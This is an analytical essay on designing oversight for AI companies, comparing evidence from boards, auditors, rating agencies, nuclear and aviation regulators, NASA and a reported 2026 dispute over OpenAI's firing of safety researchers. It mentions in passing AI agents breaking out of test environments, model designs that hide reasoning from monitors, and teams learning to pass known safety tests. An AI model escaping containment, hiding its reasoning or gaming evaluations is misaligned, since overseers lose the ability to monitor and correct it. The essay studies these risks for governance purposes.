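| Faleye and colleagues | Independent directors sit on several committees | Mostly the company | Dismissals, pay, acquisitions, innovation |
| Adams and colleagues | More work goes to outsider-only committees | The company, partly under new rules | Directors' share purchases, acquisitions, value |
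| Adams | Directors say they mainly evaluate managers | The director and the company | Directors' sense of being informed and heard |
| Armstrong and colleagues | More independent directors | Stock exchanges | Openness to investors |
| Duchin and colleagues | More outside directors | Lawmakers and stock exchanges | Financial performance |
| Belot and colleagues | A separate supervisory board | The company | Choice of board, dismissals |
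| Ellul and Yerramilli | A powerful risk officer and an active committee | The bank | Extreme losses, bad loans, profits |
| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | A risk committee or risk officer | Lawmakers | Bank risk |

Some of the apparent conflict arises because the measures differ. Adding two independent directors gives a board more people to do the work, while giving each existing director another committee leaves them less time. Adding directors could therefore plausibly improve a company's reporting, and adding committees could weaken its advice. Faleye and colleagues also found that the same board can catch more accounting tricks and approve worse acquisitions.

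The studies of compulsory changes are better at ruling out other features of the company as explanations for the result. However, they measure the effect on companies that had not wanted the change, some of which may have had good reasons. Duchin and colleagues found that the rules hurt companies where outsiders had difficulty getting information. Companies that choose strong monitoring are probably more likely to make it work, which would make voluntary monitoring look better than compulsory monitoring even if all the analyses were correct.

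### How far does this apply to AI safety?

The finding about workload probably applies best to AI companies, because a director who sits on three committees has less time for each in any industry. An AI company that assigns all its oversight work to the same two or three experts will probably get less advice from them.

The evidence on candour is weaker and harder to apply to AI oversight. These studies concern chief executives and directors, but the person who suspects a gap in a model's filter may work several levels below the chief executive and never meet the board. A safety committee with access to the model would probably also rely less on what managers tell it than directors do when they judge an acquisition.

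The board studies support monitoring as a way to encourage honest reporting. Faleye and colleagues found that managers exaggerated profits less under boards that monitored more. Exaggerating this year's profits is similar to reporting only the tests that a safety filter passed. The comparison isn't exact, because accounting standards for profits are much more detailed than AI companies' standards for safety tests, but exaggerated profits are closer to a safety failure than a disappointing patent is.

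Few of the outcomes studied resemble accidents. Apart from those in the bank studies, the closest are in *The Dark Side of Outside Directors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), which describes what happened after outside directors left unexpectedly. Their companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts, be sued by shareholders or suffer an extreme fall in share price. The suggested reason is that directors leave when they see trouble coming, to protect their reputations or avoid extra work. A well-known scientist on a safety committee might be tempted to leave for the same reasons, and the company would then lose its most capable monitor shortly before the monitoring was needed.

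A loss to shareholders can also be worth accepting. Adams and colleagues say that regulators may have to trade lower company values for fewer corporate failures. Suppose an AI company is worth $100 billion, and its new safety committee lowers that by 0.45% to 2.49%, the range in their study. Shareholders would lose $450 million to about $2.5 billion. If a serious misuse of the company's model would do $50 billion of damage to other people, the committee would be worth that loss if it cut the chance of misuse by at least 0.9 percentage points on the lower estimate, or 5 points on the higher one. The study looked at acquisitions and patents, so it can't show whether a safety committee would reduce the chance of misuse by that much.

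## What happened where auditors, raters and regulators also gave advice?

Auditors, credit rating agencies and government regulators provide better evidence than company boards of what happens when monitors also advise. This is because laws separated some of their monitoring and advisory roles on known dates, and some of them had to publish what they earned from advice.

Combining the roles can do two kinds of harm. A monitor who also advises may go easy on his own work or on a paying customer, and the people being monitored, like the filter manager, may keep quiet. Either can happen without the other, since a lenient auditor may still know a client well and a strict inspector may be told little.

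### Auditors who sold consulting

In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed heavy debts, and Enron collapsed at the end of 2001. Several other large companies had accounting scandals around the same time. Congress then created a regulator, the PCAOB, to oversee auditors. In 2003, the PCAOB testified that the scandals had left ordinary Americans with the impression that outside accountants would help executives falsify their accounts.

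The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 limited what auditors of public companies may sell to the companies they audit. The banned services, listed in a textbook summary from Pressbooks, include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets and doing the client's internal audit. Most of these would lead auditors to review their own work, as when a firm audits its own valuation of a client's factory. The law allows some other services if the client's audit committee approves them in advance. The main one is tax advice, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

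An accounting firm can still sell the banned services to companies it doesn't audit. The law therefore separates auditing from advising for each client but lets the firm keep its expertise in both.

It is less clear that consulting had harmed audits in general. Researchers could test this from 2001, when American companies first had to publish what they paid their auditors for other work. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found in 2002 that companies whose auditors earned relatively more from other services made larger unexplained adjustments to their profits. A year later, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew took each company's performance into account when measuring the adjustments, and most of the link disappeared. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found no sign that auditors who depended on a client's consulting fees were more reluctant to warn that the client might not survive.

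Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz studied in 2004 whether companies that bought more services from their auditors later had to correct their accounts more often. They found no consistent link for information systems or internal audit, two of the services Congress had just banned auditors from selling to companies they audited. Companies that bought more tax services had fewer corrections. The auditors may have learned things from the tax work that helped them catch errors, or careful companies may buy more tax advice.

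These results don't show that Congress was wrong. Concern for their reputation and the risk of being sued may be enough to keep most auditors honest, even when the consulting fees are large. But the ban could still be worthwhile if it prevented an occasional disaster, which would be hard to detect in an average over thousands of ordinary companies. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* says the limits on auditors seem to be working so far. However, the same law also gave auditors a new regulator and made chief executives certify their accounts, so we can't tell how much of any later improvement came from the consulting ban.

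### Rating agencies in India

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the grades, but the borrowers usually pay for them. Many agencies also sell advice, such as an assessment of how buying a competitor would affect a company's rating. In 2001, the year before Fitch began selling such assessments, its chief executive, Robin Monro-Davies, warned that once an agency has promised a company a top rating, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards."

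In 2010, India's financial regulator ordered rating agencies to disclose which of the companies they rated had also bought other services from them, and what share of each company's payments to the agency went to those services. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used the disclosures to study 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, of which 473 had bought such services.

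After allowing for industry, companies that bought other services had ratings about three notches higher than companies that didn't. (A notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+.) Most of that gap probably isn't due to bias, because the buyers tended to be larger, more profitable and less indebted. So Baghai and Becker compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't. If the bias came in whole notches, roughly three companies in ten would get one notch more than they otherwise would. The gap also grew with the amount the company paid.

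A difference of one notch can determine which investors may buy a company's bonds. Indian insurers in the pension and annuity business could buy only corporate bonds rated AA- or better, and the minimum for mutual funds was BBB-. Baghai and Becker looked separately at companies whose agencies disagreed and that had a rating not far below one of these minimums from an agency they weren't paying for advice. Agencies that these companies did pay for advice rated them about one notch higher. This estimate is probably too high, because choosing companies with a low rating from an agency not paid for advice makes the paid agency look generous by comparison.

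Companies that the agencies had advised defaulted more often over the following year than others with the same rating. Their default rate was about one percentage point higher, in a sample where the average was 3.8%. The higher ratings might have been deserved if the agencies had learned something good about these companies while advising them, but then the companies should have defaulted less often. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, since it has to compare different companies with each other.

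Baghai and Becker can't tell whether the agencies were lenient with good customers or whether the customers had learned how to get past the agencies' models. The second possibility would be just as bad for safety testing. If the engineer who will review the filter tells the team which long conversations he plans to try, the team can block those and leave the rest of the problem alone. He may then apply the tests strictly and still learn nothing, so he would need to keep some of them secret from the people he advised. An outside assessor embedded in an AI company could run into the same difficulty.

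The bias appeared even though the agencies already had safeguards. They sold their other services through separate subsidiaries, and CRISIL, the largest agency in India, had a written policy to protect its rating analysts from commercial influence. The disclosure rule was also in force throughout the period, so publishing the payments didn't remove the bias, although the bias may have been worse before the rule. Separating departments may do little if everyone knows that the same owner receives the income from both.

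In 2009, American regulators barred credit rating agencies from rating products they had helped to design. It is hard to define what counts as help, because an agency that explains why it won't give a top rating also tells the borrower what to change. The regulators still allowed such explanations, since forbidding them would have made ratings harder to understand. An AI safety reviewer who rejects a filter has the same problem, because reporting that it fails after the twelfth message also tells the developer what to fix.

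The bias in India was 0.3 notches on a scale of about 20, which gives some idea of how much advising softens a monitor. That looks much milder than in the earlier example of deterrence, where a reviewer who had helped to design the test reported only 40% of the gaps he found. But a rating agency can shade its opinion slightly, whereas a reviewer either reports a gap or doesn't. Where a small change of opinion decides whether a model may be released, even a mild bias could matter about as much as it did for companies just below AA-.

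### Internal auditors

Companies expect their internal auditors to give advice as well as assurance, so the profession has written rules for people who do both. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) presume that an auditor can't be objective about an activity he was responsible for in the previous 12 months. If the engineer ran the filter team until March, he couldn't give assurance on the filter until the following March.

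The rule for advice is looser, with no fixed waiting period. If the department has to audit the filter after advising on it, the head of audit must confirm that the kind of advice it gave doesn't impair its objectivity, and must choose staff with this in mind. That is reasonable for an auditor who once gave an hour's training on how to keep test records, but riskier for one who suggested the whole design of the test, especially as the head of audit may have nobody else who understands filters. I would be more comfortable if someone outside the department judged whether the advice impaired its objectivity. The standards do require an outsider to oversee the audit of any function that the head of audit is personally responsible for.

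The standards also warn against basing auditors' pay mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, which would reward auditors for being agreeable. They warn against judging auditors by how many problems they find, too, because that would give auditors a reason to report every trivial fault and managers a reason to tell them as little as possible. The standards became the basis for assessing audit departments in January 2025, under Institute of Internal Auditors guidance, so there has been little time to see how well they work.

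Independence and competence in internal audit were linked to better accounts only where a company had both, according to *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (Abbott, Daugherty and colleagues, 2016). The study drew on a survey of the heads of internal audit at 189 large American companies in the Fortune 1000. It measured competence by the average hourly cost of the audit staff, and independence partly by whether the board's audit committee or management had more influence over the department. It judged the accounts by unusual adjustments to profits, which can be a sign that managers are manipulating the figures.

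This fits the earlier deterrence example, in which a monitor had to find a gap before it could report it. Suppose an auditor reports half of the errors he finds, then becomes independent enough to report them all. If he finds 60% of the errors in the accounts, the share reported rises from 30% to 60%, but if he finds only 10%, it rises from 5% to 10%. A safety committee that replaced its engineers with distinguished outsiders who had never tested a model might find hardly any gaps, though it would be more willing to report them.

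An internal audit department can also look independent on paper without being so. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* cites earlier research in which 96% of heads of internal audit agreed that they reported to the audit committee. If nearly all departments have the right reporting line, it can't explain why some do better than others, so the paper's survey asked who really had influence over the department. As with many of the board studies, the companies chose their own arrangements, and those that spend more on audit staff and give the audit committee more say may care more about honest accounts.

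### The regulator that promoted nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Like advice, promotion can soften a regulator, because a regulator that has encouraged companies to build reactors will find it awkward to call them unsafe. In 1972, the commission held public hearings on emergency cooling systems for reactors. The hearings revealed that some of its own experts doubted that its safety rules were good enough, and critics accused it of discouraging those experts from speaking up.

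Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and separated its two roles more completely than most governments have. It gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in January 1975, and research and development to another agency.

Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which concluded that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the new regulator. This isn't surprising, since the regulatory staff had come from the old agency.

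Separating regulation from the promotion of nuclear power also did little to improve the flow of information. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water. The operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open. The regulator and the reactor's manufacturer both knew about the incident in Ohio, and an engineer at the manufacturer had urged the company to warn operators, but neither got a clear warning to Three Mile Island.

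We can't tell from one reorganisation and one accident whether the split made reactors safer. The old commission had approved the construction of the damaged reactor, so the new one inherited some of the danger. We also don't know what the old commission would have done if it had survived.

### Keeping confessions away from the enforcer

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects workplaces and fines employers who break its rules, so small businesses have a reason not to ask it whether a machine is dangerous. Since the 1970s, OSHA has also funded a free consultation service, which is run mostly by state agencies and universities and kept separate from inspections. Its consultants can't fine employers and ordinarily don't tell inspectors what they find.

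In return, the owner must promise to fix any serious hazard by an agreed date. If he doesn't fix it, the consultant must refer him to the enforcement side. An owner who wants to fix his machine therefore risks little by asking for advice, but one who only wants to know how much trouble he is in may prefer not to ask.

The evidence for inspections is better than the evidence for consultations. In 2012, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared businesses that California had randomly chosen for inspection with similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected businesses relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The effect of consultations is harder to measure because owners who ask for one probably already care more about safety. The free consultation service may well encourage owners to ask for help, but that doesn't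 make it a replacement for inspection.

Pilots had a similar reason to keep quiet about their mistakes. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction for the approach. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn other airlines.

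The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA could also fine pilots and suspend their licences, and many didn't trust it with reports of their own mistakes. In 1976, NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports. It removes the names before sharing what it learns.

Pilots also have an incentive to report, because the FAA usually won't penalize an unintentional violation that the pilot reports to NASA within ten days, even if the FAA learns of it from another source. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. NASA has received about two million reports.

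That number shows that people will report their own mistakes under the right conditions, but not which condition matters most. Some pilots would report to help others, and some because they suspect that an air traffic controller has already noticed the mistake. If the second group is large, a company that copied the confidentiality without the protection from punishment would get far fewer reports. The reports also can't show how often pilots make mistakes, because nobody knows how many go unreported. Flying has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and warning systems all contributed.

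### Did Britain's inspection fee silence anyone?

In October 2012, Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), began charging businesses for its inspectors' time when they found a serious enough breach of safety law. The same inspectors also gave advice. If monitoring makes people less willing to talk, the new fee ought to have made businesses less open with inspectors.

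The best-known review, by an independent panel in 2014, concluded that the feared problems had not appeared "to any significant or serious extent" and that inspectors and businesses generally still worked together, according to the trade magazine HSM. It also found no evidence that the fee had influenced inspectors' enforcement decisions.

This was not a strong test. Construction Management reported that the panel did no research of its own and relied on the regulator's data. The panel acknowledged in its conclusions, reproduced in LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention*, that it was difficult to reach a definitive judgement so early. A business that had decided not to phone an inspector for advice would also be easy to miss in the inspectors' records. Still, this case is not evidence for the silence argument.

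The fee caused a different problem because the regulator now earned money by finding breaches. It had raised about £10 million this way by the end of January 2014. Martin Temple, who led the government's *Health and Safety Executive triennial review 2014* (2014), looked at the fee because so many people had complained about it, although it wasn't part of his brief. Logistics Matters' *HSE told to reform fee for intervention or phase it out* (2014) reports his concern that the fee had damaged the regulator's reputation for impartiality. Prospect, the union that represents inspectors, also wanted to end the link between fines and funding, according to Construction Management.

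HSE sent disputes about the fee to a panel of two HSE members and one independent person. A company called OCS later challenged this process. Pinsent Masons reported that the judge who allowed the case to proceed thought it arguable that HSE was unlawfully acting as judge in its own cause. HSE then planned to make the process independent. Apparently, being paid to find faults can compromise a monitor's impartiality, as can being paid to overlook them.

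### Each harm needs its own remedy

To stay tough, a monitor must have no financial ties to the people it monitors and must not review its own work. It can still see the advice they get from others. If Enron had hired another firm for its consulting, Andersen's auditors could have read everything that firm wrote and done a better audit.

A company that wants people to keep sharing information has to restrict where that information goes, and who pays for the reporting system matters much less. The FAA funds NASA's reporting system, but pilots use it because their names don't reach the FAA.

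The table shows how I think each remedy affects the two harms. Only the second-column entries on auditors and raters are based on much measurement.

| Remedy | Does it keep the monitor tough? | Does it help people speak openly? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on selling advice to audit clients | Probably, though studies disagree about how much harm the advice did | Only if the new adviser keeps what it hears from the auditor |
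| Separate departments under one owner | Not fully, judging by the Indian raters | Only if information stays within the advisory department |
| Publishing what clients pay for advice | Not fully, judging by the Indian raters | No |
| A waiting period before auditing an activity one ran | Partly | Hardly |
| Confidential reports to a body that can't punish | No, the enforcer still needs its own safeguards | Probably, especially with protection from penalties |

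Both American programmes limit confidentiality, but OSHA's exception for serious hazards would be more useful to an AI company than the other programme's exception. Under a similar rule, the filter manager could ask an adviser about long conversations, and the adviser would keep this confidential as long as the team fixed the gap before the launch. If the team refused, the adviser would have to report it. The rule would work well for a manager who was unsure about the filter and wanted help, but a manager who already meant to launch with the gap would not ask. The company would also have to define "serious" in advance, which is easier for OSHA's consultants because they have extensive workplace rules to follow.

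## How does the choice affect the influence of safety staff?

Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of a company's AI systems. They often know about a problem long before any director does, so an oversight body depends on them for much of what it learns. The company can ask safety staff to help the product teams or to police those teams, and this choice partly determines what safety staff hear and whether anyone acts on it.

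Suppose a safety engineer spends six months in the team that builds the filter. He hears early about the filter's gap in long conversations, when a design change would still take only two days. But by the launch he has chosen some of the tests himself, and the filter manager writes his annual review, so he may not press the point. His colleague works in a separate department that approves launches. She has no such ties and would press the point if she knew about the gap. But she gets the test results three weeks before the launch, from a manager who knows that she can delay it, so she may never hear of the gap.

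### NASA's safety staff and the Columbia accident

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. Engineers suspected damage and asked three times during the flight for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that August that the engineers had had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have demanded proof that it was safe. One engineer drafted a blunt email about the danger but never sent it because he was reluctant to bypass his superiors.

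NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam. According to the board, they went along with the analysis instead of challenging it, and they gave worried engineers no other way to be heard. Although they were close to the work, they lacked the technical capacity and the independence to question it. They depended on the shuttle programme for resources, and the programme had a launch schedule to keep.

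The board recommended a technical authority that would be responsible for the shuttle's engineering standards and have sole power to grant waivers from them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A similar body at the AI company would decide whether a filter that gives way after twelve messages has failed, so the filter manager couldn't dismiss the problem as a minor limitation.

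### Four requirements that conflict

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who studies how organisations handle risk, had given the board advice. Congressional staff checking on NASA's reforms then asked him how one would actually design a safety organisation, a question that he admits caught him off guard. His answer is in Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, a chapter that first appeared in 2006. A safety organisation, he argues, has to be:

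- independent, so that it can challenge what senior managers assume about risk;
- involved in selected everyday decisions, such as granting waivers and reviewing readiness;
- informed about how people really do the work, which it has to find out for itself;
- informative, in that it uses what it learns to show where the organisation should act.

Woods says that these requirements conflict. Senior managers dislike hearing that their assumptions are wrong, so they tend to shut out people who challenge them. Safety staff who are shut out soon know very little and end up counting things that don't matter. Giving them a seat among senior managers doesn't solve this, and may make it worse by taking them further from the work.

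Woods calls the usual trap "cold water and an empty gun". Safety staff pour cold water on a project by raising questions that stop it. The gun is empty because they have nothing to offer when the project's managers ask what to do instead, given their deadline. Everyone listens to safety staff after an accident, but managers go back to working around them as the memory fades. Woods says this happened at NASA before the loss of both Challenger and Columbia.

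Like the board, Woods wants the safety organisation's funding and the appointment of its leaders to come directly from outside the line of command. He also wants it to have substantial resources to help the people it questions. If it found that teams handled anomalies badly, for example, it could pay for training. In the case of the filter, safety staff who objected to the launch could lend the team two engineers and the computing time to test long conversations that week. The manager would then have a reason to contact them first.

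Woods wants the same people to monitor and advise. He says little about self-review, although his scheme makes it likely. Safety staff who had paid for a better filter would then have to judge whether it was good enough. Funding for fixes also has to continue when the company feels least able to afford it, which Woods points out is when safety spending matters most.

Woods compares safety to a fishery, which every boat depends on but has a reason to overfish. Managers under pressure likewise each use up a little of the safety margin. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people often manage such shared resources well through several overlapping authorities, and that orders from a single centre work badly. Woods infers that safety also needs several centres of authority, linked by a safety organisation. The comparison supports overlapping bodies over one all-powerful safety department,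 but it is imperfect because fishermen who overfish lose their own future catch, while a product manager who uses up the safety margin may have been promoted before anything goes wrong.

Woods drew his requirements from accidents and from research on how experts notice trouble. He did not compare organisations that met them with organisations that didn't, so the requirements are more useful for identifying ways an organisation can fail than as a proven design.

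### What became of the technical authority

NASA created an independent technical authority under its chief engineer before the shuttle flew again in July 2005. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, NASA soon replaced it with a system that works through the agency's field centres and dropped "independent" from the name. Engineering, safety and health each have their own technical authorities. They work closely with projects, but the projects don't fund them and they answer to a separate chain of command.

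If a project manager and a technical authority disagree, the question goes up both their chains of command. NASA's programme rules let the manager go ahead at her own risk while she waits for an answer, provided that the next level up in each chain knows. The board had wanted the technical authority to have sole power over waivers. This arrangement is weaker, but it makes it difficult for a manager to ignore an objection quietly.

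NASA's leaders faced such objections in June 2006, at the review before the second flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching until NASA had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, and they accepted his decision because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the foam damaged the shuttle. The flight went well, but that doesn't show Griffin was right, since risky launches usually succeed too. Unlike in 2003, however, the head of safety had objected in front of everyone, and Griffin had accepted the risk knowingly and under his own name.

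### How specialists win or lose influence

A reporting line and a budget don't guarantee that anyone will listen to safety staff. Matthew Hall, Anette Mikes and Yuval Millo followed risk managers at two large British banks for about five years and published their findings in 2015. The risk managers had to compete with other experts for decision-makers' attention. They gained influence through personal connections and by putting their expertise into tools, such as reports and scenario exercises, that other managers could understand and use. A sophisticated model that only its makers could interpret might earn them respect without changing many decisions.

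This is an argument for involving AI safety staff. If the safety engineer builds a test for long conversations that any product team can run in an hour, teams will consider his question at launches he never hears about. But teams that run the test every day will learn to pass it, a problem the Indian rating agencies may also have faced. The study also covers only two banks, and it is about influence, which risk managers could gain by telling executives what they want to hear.

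In a 2019 ethnography of safety professionals in ordinary industry, David Provan, Andrew Rae and Sidney Dekker distinguished "safety work" from "the safety of work". Safety work is everything an organisation does in the name of safety, including audits, forms and reports. The safety of work is whether people are less likely to get hurt. The professionals spent much of their time on activities whose effect on danger was unclear, largely because their organisations expected it of them. Safety staff whose main job is to prove compliance to a board could easily end up spending their time the same way.

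Two studies covered staff who worked on "responsible AI", mostly on issues such as fairness and privacy. Both are now dated, because they describe technology companies before AI agents were breaking out of test environments. In a 2021 paper, Bogdana Rakova and three colleagues reported interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Many described companies that acted only under outside pressure, held nobody clearly accountable and rewarded people for other things. In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues published interviews with 25 practitioners. They found that staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships staff relied on, and that people who raised problems took a personal risk.

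The interviewees had reason to be frustrated, and nobody interviewed the product managers. Still, most of the interviewees had no power to stop anything. Their experience suggests that an advisory role alone doesn't make colleagues welcome safety staff, although the argument that monitoring drives out candour might lead one to expect that it would. A product manager with a launch in three weeks may avoid even an adviser who can't stop it, because talking to the adviser takes time.

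### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026, OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Security officers saw that some of them had set their messages to him to disappear on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

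Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of losing control of AI and that examined the attack from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, helped run the programme that prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they did so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 9 October it added that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers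 after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company says it has never fired anyone for raising concerns. It hasn't said what the researchers disclosed or to whom. Forlini (2026) got no specifics beyond a "pattern of misconduct" in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

The researchers deny it. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without details and never in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni says he heard that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, and that he never shared the company's intellectual property. Wang says she was told the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter the three published on 8 October, says that OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting and failed to remove it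 when she asked, and that she clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The letter also denies that they were the source of a press report about a model design that would be harder to monitor. Researchers can often catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and some newer designs may hide more of that reasoning. All three had warned about this inside the company. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says he believes his warnings were the real reason for his dismissal.

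Both sides agree that the researchers dealt with outsiders, but they dispute whether this broke any rules and why OpenAI fired them. Some facts favour the company. It had tolerated a lot of open criticism, including from these three. Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces an earlier post in which Korbak was glad that he was allowed to say he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does". According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a July petition to slow AI development, so if the company wanted to silence its critics, it could have fired many others. OpenAI may also have good reasons for keeping evidence about trade secrets private.

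On the other side, OpenAI gave the researchers no written reasons, and it dismissed people who had just helped outsiders examine its worst failure. Their use of disappearing messages is weak evidence, since both leakers and careful people with innocent reasons use them. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a firing offence. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or spoke to oversight bodies (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

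The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a month earlier. The rules for the Hugging Face investigation had still been taking shape during it, and employees now had to guess what was allowed. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations.

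Fear could spread among staff even if OpenAI was right to fire all three. An employee who doesn't know which rule the three broke can't tell whether she is breaking it too. Suppose she talks to outside evaluators 50 times a year and thinks each conversation has a 2% chance of later counting as a breach. If the chances are independent, she has a 64% chance of at least one breach in a year. If clear rules cut the risk to 0.1% per conversation, her yearly risk falls to about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the risk grows with each conversation, so vague rules are riskiest for the people whose job is to talk to monitors.

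It is unclear how afraid OpenAI's employees are. The claim that they are afraid comes from three people with a grievance, and frightened colleagues would be unlikely to say so in public. OpenAI could check by comparing the number and seriousness of concerns its staff raised in the months before and after October. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". If Wang is right, the auditors could miss important problems even with all the access their contracts promise.

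### What each arrangement gives safety staff

Safety staff need a way to reach the monitor, a say in design, protection from retaliation and money they control. The table shows what they would normally get under each of five arrangements. The entries are inferences from the cases above, since nobody has compared these arrangements at AI companies.

| Arrangement | Channel to the monitor | Say in design | Protection from retaliation | Control of budget |
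|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety engineers who report to product managers | Weak | Strong and early | Weak | None |
| A safety department under the chief executive | Through the executives | Good if teams consult it | Against product managers only | Some, but executives can cut it |
| A safety department funded and led from outside management | Direct | Weak unless it takes part in daily work | Strong | Strong |
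| Staff who work for a board committee | Direct | Little | Strong | The committee's |
| Engineers in product teams who answer to an independent department | Direct | Strong | Fairly strong | The department's |

OpenAI's history shows how much a safety team's influence depends on its budget. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term control of AI, resigned in May 2024. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", the computing power its research needed. The shortage slowed the research without anyone having to forbid it. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company. A company can also weaken a safety team by moving its leader. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reports that, two months after Leike resigned,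 OpenAI took Aleksander Madry off its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave him a job on AI reasoning. OpenAI said that he would still work on safety, and there may have been good reasons for the move. But if executives can reassign the head of a monitoring team whenever they like, whoever holds the post may hesitate to challenge them.

The law can also protect safety staff from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the matter. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report. The law does not list METR or similar nonprofits as recipients, so its protection may be least useful for conversations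 like those at issue in OpenAI's dismissals.

Complete immunity would be a mistake, because safety staff know secrets that competitors would pay a great deal for. Anthropic lets METR's staff work inside the company but keeps the designs of its models from them, according to Hindustan Times. A company needs to be able to dismiss a safety researcher who really does leak, but it could give up the power to do so alone. Dismissing senior safety staff could require the SSC's consent, much as Fama and Jensen expected dismissing top managers to require the board's. The committee could then judge the confidential evidence without OpenAI having to publish anything. It would have a reason to favour the staff, because they are its sources, but executives judging their own critics are at least as biased.

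A direct channel matters less if staff hesitate to use it. The letter says that Balesni was in touch with board members and senior executives about his work on keeping models monitorable, but he still lost his job. The contact may even have added to the dispute, since the letter mentions rumours about a "board-level memo" that nobody had raised with the researchers.

The arrangement in the last row of the table looks best because it gives the engineer early knowledge and an outside employer. NASA's present system is close to it. However, this arrangement costs more, and the engineer still works alongside the team. After two years, he may care more about the team's opinion than about that of the department that employs him, which he visits once a month. Rotating engineers between teams would limit this, but each new arrival would need months to learn what the last one knew.

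### Would a veto make enemies of the product teams?

Many safety professionals would rather not have a veto. They argue that if they could stop a launch, product teams would treat them as opponents, prepare defensively for meetings with them, and tell them as little as possible, much as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts. A veto also affects how its holder makes decisions. Because she would be responsible for approving a model that did harm, she may demand far more evidence than the risk justifies. Or she may save her veto for emergencies and let smaller concerns pass.

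The best reply is the experience of two OpenAI employees, who emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to move quickly so that the models could be released on time, and they added no new security measures. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries the New York Times report of this, which is based on the messages and the employees' own accounts. OpenAI said that it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

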